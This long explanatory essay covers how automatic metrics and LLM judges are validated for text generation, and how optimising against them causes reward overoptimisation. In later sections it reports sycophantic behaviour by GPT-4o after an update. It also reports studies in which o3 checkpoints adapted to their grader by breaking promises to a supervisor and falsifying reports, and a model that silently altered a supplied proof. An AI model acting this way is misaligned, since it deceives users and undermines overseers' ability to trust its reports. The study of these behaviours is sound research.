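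The metrics were more useful for identifying bad outputs than for ranking good ones. Word-based metrics had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 with human ratings among outputs that people rated as uninformative, but the correlations barely reached 0.2 among average and good outputs. People rated 79% of the outputs as good for informativeness, so the correlations were weak for most of the outputs. In one case, a system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", and the reference was "the donatello has internet". The median human rating was 6 out of 6, but the average word-overlap score, converted to the same scale, was 1.4. If this pattern is general, a metric will become less useful as systems improve, even if the task stays the same.

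Novikova and colleagues also trained a combination of metrics to predict the human ratings. Its predictions correlated highly with the ratings within one domain, but it performed poorly across domains. The researchers were more optimistic about using metrics to compare whole systems, because the system with more word overlap also had the higher informativeness rating on all three datasets. But each dataset had only two systems, so this is based on just three comparisons.

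A year later, Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* collected 284 published correlations between BLEU and human judgments from 34 papers. Reiter compares BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as the amount of virus in a patient's blood, which is used to estimate whether an AIDS drug will prolong life. The review therefore takes its thresholds from a German institute that assesses medical treatments. It calls a correlation high if it is at least 0.85, medium if it is between 0.70 and 0.85, and low if it is below 0.70.

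In Reiter's review, BLEU's correlations with human evaluations were mostly medium or high only when it was used to compare whole translation systems. Correlations were poor for single translations, and for systems that generate text from data they were poor for both whole systems and single texts. Reiter found just six correlations for other kinds of language systems, and five of them were low. The review concludes that developers can use BLEU to diagnose problems in translation systems, but that the evidence does not support using it outside translation, on individual texts, or as the main proof that a new method works.

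Even within translation, BLEU's correlation with human rankings in one year was a poor guide to the next. From 2007 to 2016, WMT reported this correlation for systems that translated news between English and German. The yearly figure ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 for German to English and from −0.43 to 0.83 for English to German. Reiter suspects that the result depends heavily on the particular systems, texts and rating protocol. Chance probably contributed to the variation too. With ten systems and a true correlation of 0.5, Fisher's formula gives a range of −0.19 to 0.86 for 95% of observed correlations, which covers most of the published values.

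Very few of these studies tested whether BLEU predicts anything beyond people's opinions of a text. Only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the output, and all the correlations it found were low or negative.

Summarisation studies have also differed on which ROUGE variant works best, so a team could cite a published study in support of almost any of them. Oliva and colleagues describe one study of news summaries in which ROUGE-4 was the strongest variant and ROUGE-1 the weakest. In a study of scientific articles, ROUGE-3 did better than variants that use shorter matches. In another study, on different data, ROUGE-1 was best.

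### Trained metrics in an unfamiliar domain

Trained metrics could be especially sensitive to a change of domain. Most of the ratings they learn from come from WMT, which often reuses the same domains, such as news, so a trained metric that does well at WMT may be benefiting from familiar material. But WMT's organisers wrote in 2022 that these metrics were "not only better, but also robust to different domains".

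To test this, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues had linguists with medical experience mark errors in translations of biomedical abstracts (*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, 2024). This produced about 25,000 segment ratings in 11 translation directions.

The researchers measured each metric's lead over a baseline in both the biomedical and the WMT data. The baseline was the average correlation of BLEU, chrF and TER (which counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference). Comparing a metric's raw correlations would not have been enough, because correlations also depend on how much the translations vary in quality, and 72% of the biomedical segments had no errors, compared with 45% in the WMT data. The researchers assumed that the three baseline metrics work equally well on both kinds of text, since they have no parameters fitted to any domain.

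The trained metrics' lead over word overlap was much smaller on biomedical text, and sometimes negative. BERTScore, which uses a language model but no human ratings, did not lose its lead in this way. Medical terms leave translators less choice of wording, which could make word overlap a better guide to quality, but if that were the whole explanation, BERTScore's lead should have shrunk too. Two metrics based on prompting a language model also lost much of their lead, but nobody outside the companies concerned knows what those models were trained on.

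Further experiments traced the problem to the step where developers fit a metric to ratings. COMET and BERTScore can use the same underlying language model. When Zouhar and colleagues trained that model on more biomedical text, BERTScore improved but COMET did not. New biomedical ratings did improve COMET, raising its correlation with the linguists' ratings from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 new ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000.

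Despite its smaller lead, COMET still had the highest correlation of any metric on the biomedical text. A hospital choosing among these metrics would have had no reason to prefer BLEU, but it should not have expected COMET to lead by as much as it did at WMT. The study covers only one new domain and single segments, so it doesn't show how well trained metrics rank whole systems on unfamiliar text.

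### Failures that older systems did not produce

New systems can make mistakes that were rare or absent when researchers validated a metric. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, some systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, mixed other languages into Bhojpuri, or wrote Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. An automatic filter helped choose the systems that people would rate, but it had not flagged any major problem with these ones.

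Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could detect catastrophic translations, defined as those the first human annotator scored below 10 out of 100. For each metric, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged translations that are catastrophic) with recall (the share of catastrophic translations that are flagged). The table gives F1 for translation from English into five languages.

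| | Serbian | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 86% | 98% | 78% | 46% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 84% | 39% | 54% | 15% |
| Claude 4 | 73% | 77% | 61% | 49% | 16% |
| MetricX-25 | 49% | 77% | 37% | 42% | 13% |
| chrF | 17% | 80% | 36% | 41% | 9% |
| Source-only sentinel | 8% | 76% | 18% | 26% | 13% |

For Serbian, the second annotator was well ahead of GPT-4.1 and far ahead of chrF. The reason for chrF's 17% is unclear. Latin-script Serbian shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference, so chrF should score it near zero and easily detect the error.

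The Arabic scores overstate how well the metrics detect catastrophic translations. If a fraction p of the translations is catastrophic, a program that flags every translation has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The source-only sentinel, which never sees the translation, scored 76%, as did more than a dozen other metrics. That is probably the score for flagging everything, which would mean that about 61% of the Arabic translations were catastrophic. If so, chrF's 80% is only slightly better than flagging everything. For Serbian, the sentinel's 8% implies that at most about 4% of the translations were catastrophic, so a score of 74% is much more impressive there.

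For Icelandic and Russian, however, where the wrong language or script was not the main problem, the second annotator did no better than the best language models. The two annotators also rarely agreed on which Russian translations were catastrophic, as the low figures for that language show. Metrics would probably do somewhat worse in practice than in the table, because the researchers chose each cut-off using the same translations on which they tested it.

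### Judges in law and medicine

A judge can also be less reliable on text written by a language model than on text written by a person. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) studied exam-style cases in German law. A solution has to state the relevant rule, define its elements, apply each element to the facts and reach a conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini graded the solutions on ten criteria.

The researchers checked the judge on 45 solutions to 15 cases. Each case had one solution from a person working alone, one from a person using AI and one from a language model. Three reviewers from a group of five graded each solution blind, and the expert who had written the case also graded it. The researchers then used the alternative annotator test, with the expert's marks as the standard, to determine whether the judge could replace a reviewer. The judge passed on human-written solutions, succeeding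 against three of the five reviewers, but succeeded against none on model-written ones. The five other judges tested also had lower success rates on model-written solutions. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with human graders was 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.64 on model-written ones.

The drop from three reviewers to none probably exaggerates the difference. Success requires a statistically significant result, and each reviewer graded only about nine model-written solutions on average, against about 18 written by people with or without AI. All six judges could therefore fail more often on the model-written solutions even if they were equally good on both. Nagl and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.95 for the judge's success rate of 0.60 and describe the pass as a promising direction, not an established result. The lower correlation is consistent with the failed test, but it comes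 from only 15 solutions. A pass on human-written answers is weak evidence that a judge works on model-written ones, so a team that plans to use a judge on model-written answers should still validate it on them.

METEOR, a word-overlap metric that also matches synonyms, worked surprisingly well in this setting. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.72 with the blind reviewers' average marks, almost as high as the judge's. German exam solutions follow a fixed structure and cite the same statutes, so good ones share a lot of wording with the reference. A metric that is poor for dialogue can be reasonable for a task with such strict conventions.

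In medicine, published results for LLM judges vary widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies and compares judges with experts wherever the studies reported one of three common statistics.

| | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

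Judges generally did better on narrow tasks with explicit criteria, such as checking a hospital summary against the patient's record, than on open-ended ones such as counselling. But the studies also used different judges, rubrics and experts, so the table cannot show how much of the variation in results comes from the task. It may also overstate the judges' performance, if researchers who found poor agreement were less likely to publish it.

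Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts. In another study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Some of that gap arises because agreeing with any one of several experts is easier than agreeing with most of them, but the 83% alone would still mislead a reader about the judge.

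Li and colleagues warn that a judge that works in one hospital may fail in another because patients, record systems and local policies differ. Treatment guidelines also change, so a judge can become outdated even if the hospital changes nothing. They recommend revalidating judges periodically and running trials in which a judge runs on real cases but clinicians don't see its verdicts.

### Checking a metric again

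Challenge sets are an inexpensive way to test a metric for specific weaknesses. A researcher might take 200 correct translations, remove a "not" from each, and count how often the metric scores the damaged version lower. The damaged version should always score lower, so no panel has to rate the translations. WMT invites research teams to build such sets each year. The 2025 sets revealed metrics that gave credit to fluent but irrelevant text, showed systematic gender bias, or behaved erratically on very poor translations.

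A challenge set covers only the errors its designers thought of, so a metric that passes every test could still fail on a common error that nobody included. A set built around missing negations, for example, would not have revealed a problem with Serbian script. Challenge sets also don't measure how often an error occurs in practice. A metric that misses half of all deleted negations could still rank systems correctly if none of those systems drops negations.

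Fresh human ratings of current outputs avoid both problems, because the errors appear as often as they do in real use. They are the most direct evidence that a metric works on a new task, and the biomedical study suggests that 1,000 of them can also noticeably improve a trained metric. But specialist raters are expensive (the biomedical linguists earned $27.50 to $37.50 an hour), and the ratings can soon become outdated because new systems may make different mistakes. A sample can also be too small to show whether the metric works, as with the 15 model-written law solutions. Developers who have tuned a system to a metric especially need new ratings.

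Where human ratings are unavailable, researchers can test metrics on artificially damaged text. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) had language models rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. A good metric should give lower scores as the damage increases. To find out whether this test can replace human ratings, the researchers ranked metrics by how well each tracked the damage and by how well each agreed with people, then correlated the two rankings.

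The correlation between the rankings exceeded 0.9 in several settings for questions about Czech and Slovak regional knowledge, answered in the original languages, but was only 0.28 to 0.49 for English-to-Czech translation. For summaries, it was 0.04 when one model did the damage and 0.83 when another did. It reached 0.79 to 0.95 for Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, partly because the standard ROUGE software discards Cyrillic letters, so ROUGE ranked low in both rankings and made them look more alike.

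Eigler and colleagues suggest that English to Czech was difficult because the systems in that evaluation were all good and therefore hard to rank. Teams most need a metric in this situation, but a test based on obvious damage may not show whether a metric can separate two good translations. Like challenge sets, the method is limited because someone has to specify the types of damage in advance. It can also be circular if the model that damages the text is later tested as the judge. The researchers say that a new task or language may still need a small set of human ratings to check that the artificial test ranks metrics as people would.

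## What happens when a metric becomes a training target

A meta-evaluation tests a metric on a fixed collection of outputs. Development teams then use the metric to choose among new outputs or to train the next version of a system, and both uses favour outputs that the metric overrates. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Much of the idea appears in the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern version to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

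Goodhart's law covers two effects. Selecting for a high score makes the score rise faster than quality. Exploiting flaws in the metric is more harmful because it can make quality fall while the score keeps rising.

### Selection

Suppose a system writes 16 translations of a sentence and a program keeps the one with the highest metric score. Assume that scores and quality follow bell curves, with a correlation ρ of 0.5 among translations of the same sentence. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the score rises by that much. Quality rises by less:

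expected gain in quality = ρ × expected gain in score = 0.5 × 1.77 ≈ 0.88 standard deviations

The program picks translations partly because they are good and partly because the metric overrates them. The quality gain of 0.88 is real, and the only mistake would be to report it as 1.77, which is the gain in score. Under these assumptions, choosing from more translations never hurts quality. With 1,000 translations, the score would rise by 3.24 standard deviations and quality by 1.62.

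Among outputs for the same input, a metric's correlation with human scores can be far below 0.5. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, drew eight translations of each source text from the 2025 WMT entries and compared several ways of ranking them with human scores. The best trained metric reached a Kendall's tau of 0.05 for English to Chinese and 0.09 for English to Russian. Language models that compared the translations in pairs reached 0.23 and 0.31. If scores were normally distributed, a tau of 0.09 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.13, and choosing the top-ranked of eight translations would improve quality by 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.66 for a tau of 0.31.

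The comparison may be unfair to the trained metrics, because developers had tuned some of the 2025 entries on similar metrics. Still, it led Wu and colleagues to use Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose among successive translations for their 2026 entry. A closely related judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was among the best metrics at WMT that year, but it would be a poor choice for evaluating this entry because it may overrate the same translations as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

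### Exploitation

Some of a metric's errors may be too rare to show up in validation. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a fluent translation that skips the hardest sentence, and the metric scores such outputs five standard deviations above average. A validation set of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of containing none, so the flaw usually wouldn't affect the metric's measured correlation with human ratings. If a program picks the highest-scoring of 16 outputs, there is only a 0.16% chance that one of them has the flaw. With 10,000 outputs, the chance rises to 63%, and the program would almost always pick a flawed output when one was present.

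Reinforcement learning repeatedly scores a system's outputs and adjusts the system to make high-scoring ones more likely. Once training has come across a kind of output that the metric overrates, the system may produce it routinely. The metric's validation data then no longer resemble the outputs it has to score. For example, a bias toward longer answers may be harmless at the lengths found in the validation data but harmful at much greater lengths.

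### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. They studied reward models, which are trained metrics that predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Tracking real preferences throughout training would have required a huge number of human ratings, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

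To measure how far optimisation had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model π and the initial model π_init:

KL = average of log(π(y) / π_init(y)) over outputs y from the optimised model

It is zero if the model has not changed, and it grows as the model produces outputs that were unlikely at the start. Choosing the best of n outputs gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for n = 16 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d = √KL, the gold score followed these curves:

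best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement in the average gold score over the initial model. The coefficient α reflects how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β reflects how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The table applies the best-of-n formula with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

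| Outputs to choose from | d | Improvement in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Replacing the language model with one five times as large did not make overoptimisation worse. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so d cannot be used to compare the two methods.

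Selection alone would not make the gold score fall if errors followed a bell curve. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to exploitation, and the early gap between proxy and gold scores to selection. Their experiment leaves out rater error, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Real raters may prefer a response that only looks right, and optimisation can exploit that too.

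Later work found similar curves for training methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, though a quadratic curve in d fits about as well. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation. Quality was measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the responses, so the standard was itself an LLM judge.

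Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

Further optimisation helps while K is below log M. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain too little information to support more improvement, and the system risks overoptimising. Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles log M, which doubles the safe K but raises the achievable gain by only 41%.

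To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but the diminishing returns are clear. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxies.

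### Translation systems tuned to metrics

Lavie and colleagues examined how much tuning on metrics had distorted WMT's 2025 results. They recalculated each metric's system-level agreement with human raters using only systems unlikely to have been tuned on metrics, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| | All systems | Systems unlikely to be metric-tuned |
|---|---|---|
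| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

Removing the systems shrank COMET-22's gap to chrF from 0.080 to 0.016, so tuning may explain most of COMET-22's poor result that year. Removing systems can change correlations for other reasons, and a few metrics' correlations fell by as much as 0.09. But most of the trained metrics improved while chrF and GPT-4.1 barely changed, as we would expect if tuning were the cause.

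Of these five metrics, the translation-only sentinel showed the largest improvement in scores, although developers had little reason to train on a metric that doesn't use the source text. It and COMET were both trained on past WMT ratings, so they probably overrate some of the same translations. A system tuned on one trained metric can therefore get inflated scores from another.

Automatic and human rankings of the same system can differ considerably. WMT's automatic ranking, AutoRank, combined five metrics for most language pairs: MetricX-24, XCOMET-XL, CometKiwi-XL and two versions of the LLM judge GEMBA. The best score is 1. One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had used reinforcement learning with a larger version of XCOMET and another GEMBA judge as its training signal. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Shy-hunyuan-MT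 came first in AutoRank for every human-evaluated language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Human raters preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro overall and placed it in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs. The table compares the two systems on six pairs, with human scores from 0 to 100.

| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT, AutoRank | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AutoRank | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human score |
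|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1.0 | 3.4 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

The score of 3.2 for Arabic probably has another cause, since many systems wrote the wrong variety of Arabic. The results do show that Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead in the automatic ranking greatly overstated its quality relative to Gemini. They don't show that metric tuning made the system worse. With only 7 billion parameters, it was the best small open system for ten language pairs, and nobody has published ratings of an untuned version for comparison.

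Combining five metrics did not prevent this. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) reports each metric's scores separately. For both Czech and Egyptian Arabic, the two LLM judges scored Gemini higher, as people did, but the three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher and outweighed the judges. The mistake can matter because the organisers used AutoRank to choose which systems human raters would assess, and AutoRank was the official result for the systems not chosen.

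### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Human feedback can also become a flawed target. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI's account includes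 no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings.

Before release, the automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

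The A/B test was weak protection because, like the new reward signal, it favoured responses that users liked at the time. A model that had learned to please users would do well on both. A larger test of the same kind would only have given the same result more precisely. After two days of wider use, the problem was clear to OpenAI, which changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

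### Models that learn what their grader rewards

Training on a metric can reward outputs that happen to exploit its errors. A capable model might also work out what a grader rewards and deliberately produce it. Gao and colleagues called this adversarial behaviour and considered their 2022 models too weak for it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot detect this, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

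The researchers therefore changed what the models had learned about the grader. They took saved versions (checkpoints) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the automated grader rewards completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then took a coding test in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

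| | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points early in training to 78 late in training. A second test, which involved falsifying a report, gave a similar result.

To check whether later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, Højmark and colleagues also tested conflicts between several authorities over neutral coding preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint followed the grader's preference over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law more strongly than the early one did. Behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. This suggests that the late checkpoint gave more weight to the grader specifically, although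 the increase was small or uncertain on some tests.

The experiment used artificial documents and unreleased checkpoints, so the percentages do not measure how often o3 breaks promises in practice. But they show that a high score can depend on what the model has learned about the scorer. The late checkpoint would get a very high honesty score from a grader that it predicted would reward honesty, but that score would be a poor guide to its behaviour under a different grader.

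### Possible remedies

Lavie and colleagues warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. The test metric must also make different errors from the training metric. XCOMET-XL is a poor check on a system trained with XCOMET-XXL, and even the translation-only sentinel seems to have the same problem to some extent. A very different metric, such as chrF, is more independent, but it can penalise a real improvement in wording. A disagreement between chrF and the training metric is therefore a reason to ask human raters.

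A separate test metric also loses its independence if the team keeps using it to make choices. If the team picked the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions, random error alone would put the winner's test score about 2.25 standard deviations above average.

An ensemble averages several metrics and helps most when the metrics make different errors. In the earlier example with 16 translations, one metric with a correlation of 0.5 improved quality by 0.88 standard deviations. Averaging four such metrics would raise the gain to 1.34 if their errors were independent, but only to 1.00 if the errors had a correlation of 0.6. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and others, which found that ensembles of reward models reduce the exploitation of errors but don't eliminate it.

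Teams can also limit optimisation. A common method is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the initial model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it had the same effect on that score as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. A limit therefore prevents damage only if the team knows where to set it. The team can't find the gold score's peak from the proxy score, which keeps rising after the gold score has started to fall, so someone has to rate outputs from several stages of training.

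Those ratings can also be used to retrain the reward model on the system's current outputs. If a team divides the distance d into k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra improvement of

β × d × log k

The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which implies that four rounds can achieve four times the best gain from one. Gains cannot keep growing this way because a system eventually runs out of easy improvements. Gao and colleagues accept that the formula must break down when the number of rounds, k, is large, and they did not test the formula. New ratings also help only if the raters notice the problem, so more thumbs-up ratings from the same users would probably not have fixed GPT-4o's flattery.

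Reward-seeking may be harder to correct. Developers usually correct a model that has learned the wrong goal by training it on cases where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. But a reward-seeking model that correctly anticipates the grader will score well on those cases too, so training has nothing to penalise. Højmark and colleagues offer a way to measure reward-seeking during training, which at least lets developers test whether a remedy works.

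### Why gaming is easier to find with accuracy

Accuracy can become a target too. Suppose a team tests 100 spam filters, each truly 90% accurate, on the same 1,000 messages. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 92.4% by luck. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting, in which a model does better on its training data than on new data, as a special case of Goodhart's law. A classifier can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Højmark and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise the hospital that took an X-ray instead of the signs of the disease.

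Newly labelled data can usually expose both problems. On another 1,000 messages, the winning filter's accuracy should fall back to about 90%, and X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital would show that the pneumonia classifier had learned the wrong thing. The new data must differ from the old in the right way, and the new labels must not repeat the old labels' mistakes, but the method of checking whether each prediction equals its label needs no new validation.

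New inputs alone do not protect a text metric in the same way. A translation system that has learned to write text the metric overrates will do so on new source texts too, so the inflated score would look reproducible. The team would need new human ratings, or a metric with different weaknesses, to discover the problem.

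## Turning open-ended tasks into checkable ones

Developers of language models can get some of the reliability of an equality check by giving them tasks whose results a program can check. For example, they can have a model write proofs in a formal language that a computer can verify, or write code that they can run automated tests on. These checks usually cover only part of what people want from the output, and the checks themselves can contain mistakes.

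### Formal proof

A theorem usually has many valid proofs, so writing one is an open-ended task. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the user writes both the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel accepts any valid proof, so nobody has to supply a reference proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. An average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

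The kernel checks only that a proof establishes the statement in the code. People still have to check that this statement is the theorem they care about. Xena gives the example of a Lean statement that a^n + b^n ≠ c^n for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but nobody could prove it. A misstatement that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. For instance, anything is true of every number that is both even and odd, because there are no such numbers.

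For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code in OpenAI's release, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily conclude that Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

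Checking a statement can take a lot of work. A Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena blogger had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest of these definitions, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right. This is reasonable, because if a group were defined wrongly, the correct one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. Running the check can also be difficult. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blogger needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it.

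Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to turn this argument into Lean code, it silently used the correct factorisation. The code compiled, which confirms the theorem but not the argument they supplied.

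Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. To control the first m derivatives of one function, a lemma in the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result uses m + 5 and is therefore weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But mathematicians who want to reuse the written lemmas still have to review the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't indicate how often translations into Lean go wrong.

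The kernel itself needs validation. In July 2026, Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel had failed to check part of a definition. The false proof also got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix for the kernel bug an hour after receiving the report.

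Lean now comes with proof checkers that have themselves been formally verified. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, provided the set theory it relies on is consistent. A compiler bug could still cause an error, so Breitner used AI to translate the checker into Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

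If two proof-checking kernels give different results for the same proof, at least one has a bug, and developers can find it without collecting human ratings. But two text metrics can give conflicting results for the same summary even when both work as designed.

### Program tests

Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Many different programs can pass the same tests, as long as each behaves correctly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such checks to train models. In its simplest form, a model gets a reward of 1 if its code passes the tests or its final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, and 0 otherwise.

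*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-known example of training a model on checkable answers. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, using only rule-based rewards for correct answers and a required format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this training because the model might exploit them. The rules did not check whether the reasoning was correct, so a wrong argument that happened to reach the right number received the same accuracy reward as a correct one.

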